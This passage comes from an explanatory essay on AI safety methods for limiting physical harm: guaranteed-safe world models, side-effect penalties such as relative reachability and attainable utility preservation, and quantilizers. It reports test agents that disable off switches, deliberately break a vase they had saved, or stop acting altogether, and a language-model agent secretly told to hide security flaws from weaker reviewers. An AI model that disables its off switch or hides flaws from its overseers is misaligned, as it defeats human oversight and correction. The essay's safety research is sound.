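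When they published the proposal, verification was slow and difficult even for fairly simple programs, and they hoped AI would make it easier. The machine-checked mathematics of 2026 is some evidence that it will, though proving a theorem isn't the same as verifying a controller. The model and the specification now look harder to get right than the verification.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by proposing that a model include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand days, this guarantees a probability of only 37% if ε is one in a thousand per day, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The formula is useful, but it requires an estimate of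 ε, and a chemist in 1930 would have had no good way to estimate the chance that her model of a refrigerator had left out the ozone layer.

Their next reply is that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would mean that accurate models are possible. This is a good argument about a system that schemes to gain power, but it doesn't cover accidental harm. People damaged the atmosphere with CFCs without having an accurate model of it. An AI's model could also be accurate but too complicated for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and ease of auditing when a model has to predict human behaviour.

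Finally, they point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They are right that ordinary review also relies on beliefs that could be wrong. But people may trust a proof more than a colleague's opinion, so if both leave out the same effect, the proof could make them less careful.

The most ambitious version of the proposal would use models that a machine has verified against the basic laws of physics, but those would leave gaps too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of those laws wouldn't show whether a molecule poisons people, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe. The danger of a mirror bacterium would also depend on biological facts that have to be observed.

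The proposal handles some of the three kinds of failure better than others. It could expose a booby trap if the specification rules out what the trap does. It would stop a system from seizing computers during its search only if the guarantee covered the system's own operation as well as the finished design. It leaves the separate question of containment open.

The most useful idea for the fusion generator is Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion for how to model people. The model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what each person will do, and the verifier has to show that the design is safe in every case. If there were a limit on how much energy the generator could release at once, the verifier would reject the design because some owner could rebuild it to exceed that limit, even if nobody had thought of a bomb. If the limit were low, the same test would also reject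 a can of petrol, so people would have to decide which modifications to consider and how large an explosion to tolerate. These are ordinary engineering choices, much easier than writing down everything that people value.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Dalrymple when he wrote the paper, has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these methods, with £59 million. The programme's first projects covered the mathematics for writing and combining world models, and ARIA chose practical settings such as energy networks to try the approach. An electricity grid is a sensible place to start because engineers already have reliable equations for it and can say fairly exactly what counts as a failure, which isn't yet true of molecular machinery.

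## Can limits on physical effects fill the gap?

Engineers can prove that a design respects its limits only after somebody has written the limits down. In the data centre, nobody set a limit on groundwater use, so Plan B, which drains the groundwater to cool the machines, scores 9 points and beats the ordinary process at 6. Some researchers have looked for ways to limit physical harm without a list of harms. A designer could subtract points from plans that greatly change what remains possible afterwards, or limit how hard the system searches for a high score.

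### Subtracting points for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that would walk around a vase in its path but would still break eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too. Their agent instead receives, at every step, a total reward of

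r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β sets how heavily that movement counts. Walking around the vase takes only a little longer, so the penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues call their version of d relative reachability. They write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, it shrinks with distance, so with a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and N is the number of possible states, then

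d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over every state y. In words, d is the average loss of reachability, and gains count as zero.

In a very simple data centre, the groundwater is either full or empty and the machines are either on or off, so there are four states, all of which the system can reach at the start. If the water never comes back, draining it puts two of the four out of reach, so d is 0.5 (ignoring the discount). With β at 8, Plan B loses 4 points and drops to 5, and the system chooses the ordinary process without needing to be told that the neighbours have wells.

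The same calculation shows a weakness. If the model includes a coffee mug that is either whole or broken, there are eight states, and breaking the mug also puts half of them out of reach. Breaking the mug then gets the same penalty as draining the groundwater. If the designers describe the water in 100 levels instead of two, the penalty for draining it is almost twice the penalty for breaking the mug. The penalty depends on how finely the designers divide up the world, which may have little to do with what people care about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback, but that brings back part of the problem of specifying what people value.

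The exact calculation also compares every pair of states. A world with only 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation isn't practical beyond gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create new bad behaviour. Using the state of the world when the agent started, an obvious choice, gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. On a scale from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and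 the starting baseline scored 0, because it took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

Designers can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer then eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline gives an agent a reason to undo its own good work, which is known as offsetting. In another test, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the intact vase counted as a deviation, and after collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this test, while relative reachability with its usual discount scored 0. A maintenance system with the same penalty might mend a leaking pipe, collect its points and then reopen the leak.

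The stepwise baseline avoids both problems in these tests. It compares the agent's action at each step with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once, when it saves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. A vase just placed on a belt is still whole for a few seconds, so to count delayed damage, the designers also have to simulate what follows if the agent does nothing more.

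Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so with inaction as the baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Many industrial processes have the same problem. If a reactor needs constant cooling, inaction leads to an explosion, and almost any lesser damage goes unpenalized. Designers could instead use a safe shutdown procedure as the baseline, but somebody has to write one for each process, and a new kind of machine might not have one.

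### Preserving the ability to do other things

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures an agent's impact by how much its actions change its ability to achieve other goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reasoned that breaking expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, even without knowing what it is.

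The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Doing nothing is written ∅. The agent's reward for an action becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The fraction divides the sum of the changes in what the agent could achieve by the sum of what it could achieve by default, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose the data centre has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the system does nothing, and draining the groundwater changes those values to 4, 1 and 10. The changes add up to 15 and the defaults to 30, so with λ at 8, Plan B loses 8 × 15/30 = 4 points and again drops below the ordinary process.

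The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. Gains need to count because an agent that is about to be shut down can't achieve anything afterwards, so disabling its off switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize this.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, each with a different temptation:

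- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody can move it
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- saving a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- blocking a pallet that is on its way to somebody

AUP behaved well in all five tests, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary agent in two. In further tests, five random auxiliary goals were enough for AUP to avoid the damage in the crate test. This version of relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it ignored gains, and the vase test because it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains. The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, while a version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

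Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, a game based on the grid of living and dead cells that Christiano used in his glider example. The game has billions of possible states, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking near it. The agents earned points for building or removing patterns and nothing for leaving fragile green cells alone. This version of AUP averaged the changes over the auxiliary goals, though it used only one, and didn't divide by the default values. A small neural network produced the auxiliary goal from random exploration. The team measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

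| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

These results are good for a method given no information about green cells, but much of the damage remained. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did less damage than AUP agents on two of the tasks. But they usually earned no reward when new cells kept appearing, because the state changed whatever they did. AUP also reduces side effects only once an agent has learned to avoid them. Turner and colleagues note that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training, which is acceptable in a game but not in a laboratory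 that handles dangerous organisms.

In both papers, the agent failed at its task when the penalty weight λ was too high. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving at high values of λ. In the gridworlds, it never reached the goal if λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the game and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for reaching it was exactly λ, while the reward was 1.

### Why new technology counts as a side effect

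A working nanofactory would make a system far better at achieving almost any goal, so under AUP it would be an enormous side effect. If it raised each of the three auxiliary values from 10 to 1,000, the changes would add up to 2,970. Dividing by 30 and multiplying by a λ of 8 gives a penalty of 792 points, so the system won't build the factory if it is worth 9 points to its owners.

The designers could reduce λ to 0.08. The penalty for the factory then falls to 7.92 points, slightly less than its reward, and the system builds it. But the penalty for draining the groundwater falls to only 0.04 points, so Plan B scores 8.96 and is again the best plan for the data centre. A λ low enough to permit the new technology is too low to prevent ordinary damage. Offering a much larger reward for the factory would have a similar effect, since a 4-point penalty for harm hardly matters when the project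 earns thousands of points.

Penalizing only losses would avoid this, because a factory mostly creates options and destroys few. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains as well can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone. But when they tested agents that could disable their own off switch, the agents did so if their penalty ignored gains and compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Designers therefore have to choose between a penalty that blocks powerful new tools and one that lets the system make itself harder to stop.

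They might also exempt the factory itself and penalize everything else. They would then have to say which of the factory's effects they intended, and a machine that can make nearly anything has an extremely large number of effects. A battery or a better pump has few enough effects that the exemption might work well.

These penalties also depend on the system's predictions, so in 1930 they would have missed the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer. And they measure only the system's own options, so a system that publishes plans for Wentworth's fusion generator may still be able to pursue all its auxiliary goals, even if people use the plans to build many bombs.

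### From grids to software

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since applied a similar penalty to a language-model agent working on real software. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received 300 real bug reports and wrote three fixes for each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the highest-effort fix. Ten copies of a weaker model scored each fix without knowing what to look for. The penalty was the total difference between their scores for that fix and their scores for the lowest-effort fix, which was always honest.

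The system adjusted its level of caution, λ, as it went. With a target of 5% flawed fixes, each flawed fix it chose raised λ by 0.285, and each safe one lowered it by 0.015. Nineteen safe fixes therefore cancel one flawed fix, so the rate of flawed fixes settles at about one in twenty.

Always choosing the least effort solved 12.0% of the problems. With the 5% target, the agent solved 14.3%, and 5.0% of its chosen fixes contained a planted flaw. With no penalty, it solved 29.0%, but 55% of its chosen fixes were flawed. The safety target therefore roughly halved the share of problems solved, partly because the safe fallback in this design was always the least thorough attempt.

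This takes the basic idea beyond small simulated worlds, but it doesn't show that a penalty can limit physical damage. Overman and Bayati replaced AUP's measure of what the agent can achieve with reviewers' opinions, so they were partly testing oversight. Setting λ also requires observing some failures, which would be unacceptable with molecular factories if it meant letting one in twenty escape. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

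Robots that work beside people already have limits on their speed and force. Those limits are useful because engineers set them for a known hazard, such as a heavy arm crushing someone. Relative reachability and AUP are meant to cover hazards that nobody has thought of, but none of the experiments described here tested either method on a physical robot.

### Choosing from plans that people might have written

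Designers can also keep the score unchanged but make the system search less hard for high-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system called a quantilizer that does this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans human engineers would write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q, which is the top 1% if q is 0.01.

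This limits the expected harm even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Let D(a) be the chance that the base distribution produces plan a. The best fraction holds a share q of the total probability, so choosing only from that fraction multiplies the chance of each plan inside it by 1/q. No plan's chance rises above D(a)/q, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also proves. Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is zero or more. Expected harm is the sum over all plans of chance times harm, and no term in that sum grows by more than a factor of 1/q. Therefore

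expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base distribution / q

Imagine a million equally likely plans, one of which is a disaster. With q at 0.01, the system chooses at random among the 10,000 plans with the highest scores. In the worst case, the disaster is among them, and the system picks it one time in 10,000. A system that always takes the plan with the highest score might pick the disaster every time.

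A quantilizer is also less likely to delegate its task to something more dangerous. A system that accepts any plan above some threshold could meet that threshold by building a powerful optimizer to do the work, much like the strawberry AI that builds more superintelligences because doing so is convenient. If engineers would hardly ever do this, a quantilizer will do it rarely too. But engineers now delegate much of their work to AI systems, so this step might no longer be rare in a distribution based on present-day engineers.

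How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a co-writer of a newsletter post on risk-averse AI from the research organisation Forethought. Drawing 100 plans from the trusted distribution and using the best one gives a similar guarantee. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the chance that any of the 100 is disastrous is at most one in 10,000. This is practical when the plans are written by a language model that people trust.

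A more common way to keep a language model close to a trusted one is to penalize its average drift during training, but this doesn't cap the probability of each plan as a quantilizer does. Suppose the trusted model picks a disastrous plan once in a million times. A new model that picks it 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average drift of about 1.06 on the usual logarithmic scale. A quantilizer with the same average drift has a q of about 0.35 and can pick that plan at most about three times in a million.

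### Where the guarantee fails

Taylor's bound assumes that harm can't be negative. Carey considers what happens when the score leaves out good effects as well as bad ones. If a plan could be enormously better than its score, only pure imitation of the trusted distribution keeps a guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard the plans with the largest hidden benefits. For instance, the engineers at the chemical plant might routinely carry out a safety check that slightly lowers throughput. Most plans in the top 1% for throughput may skip it.

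Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulations, using recordings of people. A car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but its score rewarded being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score rewarded leaning forwards. In a pinball game, the score could be raised without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximize the score exploited all three flaws, and quantilizers did better at the intended task each time. Compared with plain imitation, quantilizers did somewhat worse with the car and the pinball game, and much better only with the robot, with q at 0.01. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so in these tests the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

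Quantilizing also gives weaker protection over long projects if the system quantilizes each step separately. If a disaster requires two unusual steps and people take each of them one time in a thousand, they cause it once in a million projects. With q at 0.01, the system could take each step one time in ten and cause the disaster once in a hundred projects. To keep the limit at one in 10,000, it has to treat the whole project as a single choice, which requires a trusted distribution over whole projects, including ones that nobody has ever attempted.

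### A design found once in a trillion samples

A quantilizer can't reliably find a plan unless q is about as small as that plan's chance in the base distribution. If human engineers would write down a working nanosystem design once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 finds one at most once in ten billion. To find one reliably, it needs a q of about one in a trillion. The limit on its chance of causing a disaster is the chance in the base distribution divided by q. If the base chance is one in a million, that limit is a million, which gives no protection because a probability can't be greater than one.

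The table shows the same calculation for easier tasks, always with a base disaster chance of one in a million.

| How often the base distribution solves the task | q needed | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | No limit |
| 1 in a trillion | 10⁻¹² | No limit |

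Losing the guarantee doesn't make disaster likely. With q at one in a trillion, the system is choosing among working nanosystem designs, and if one in a thousand of those is harmful, the risk might be about one in a thousand. But people who argue over direct hazard disagree about that fraction, and Taylor's bound can't help them estimate it. For the bound to stay at one in 10,000 with such a small q, the base distribution would have to produce a disaster no more than once in ten thousand trillion attempts, and no record of past engineering could establish a rate that low.

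So quantilizers work best where people succeed occasionally and disasters are much rarer than successes. Tuning a heating system, scheduling repairs and improving a battery probably qualify. Searching for a catalyst among 10,000 candidates might too, because testing a wrong one in a small flask is very unlikely to hurt anybody outside the room. A system that does these jobs ten or a hundred times as reliably as people could be worth a lot, though none of them is a pivotal act.

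### Engineering in stages

People could bring harder tasks into this range by dividing them into stages. Suppose a design that turns up once in a trillion attempts has six parts, and engineers who have the previous parts would find the next part once in a hundred attempts. Six chances of one in a hundred multiply to one in a trillion. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 can do each stage, and if the base chance of disaster is one in a million at each stage, the total risk is at most six in 10,000.

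The condition about the base chance is demanding because it has to hold at each stage, given everything the earlier stages have produced. Otherwise, a slow accumulation of unusual steps could lead to the two-step kind of disaster. People therefore have to test each part, learn how it behaves and then decide which next steps they trust. The task also has to divide into parts that they can recognise as progress. Cowie and colleagues' work on silicon looks suitable, since they could measure how often each transfer of carbon atoms succeeded before trying a longer chain. Nobody knows whether the whole path to a nanofactory divides up this way.

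Side-effect penalties also work better when they are loosened in stages. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ, at which the agent does little or nothing, and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safer than starting low because the agent's early failures will mostly be doing too little. Similarly, the data centre's owners could let the system pump for a week and check the neighbours' wells before allowing more. A modest target with a stated level of confidence, like the one that left most of the chemical plant's containment in place, also gives the system a stopping point.

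Limiting supplies is even simpler. A factory that makes its own mass every 1,000 seconds could grow from a milligram to a gram in under three hours. If its owners provide only a gram of the purified chemicals it needs, it stops growing there, whether or not its design accounts for side effects. This works for the immobile factories that Phoenix and Drexler preferred, but not for a machine that can use whatever materials it finds outdoors.

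The case for stages is strongest when damage shows up early, grows with scale and can be reversed. A falling water table meets the first two conditions, and the third if the pumps stop soon enough. Small trials of CFCs would have missed the danger, because one leaking refrigerator does no noticeable harm to the ozone layer. Creating the first living mirror bacterium may already be irreversible. A staged programme could still stop before that step, as the mirror-life scientists recommended, but only if somebody can tell in advance which step can't be undone.

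Working in stages also takes time. If each of the six stages took a year, the project would take six years, and Yudkowsky allows at most two for a pivotal act. Staged engineering therefore appeals much more to people who doubt that timetable or think governments could extend it.
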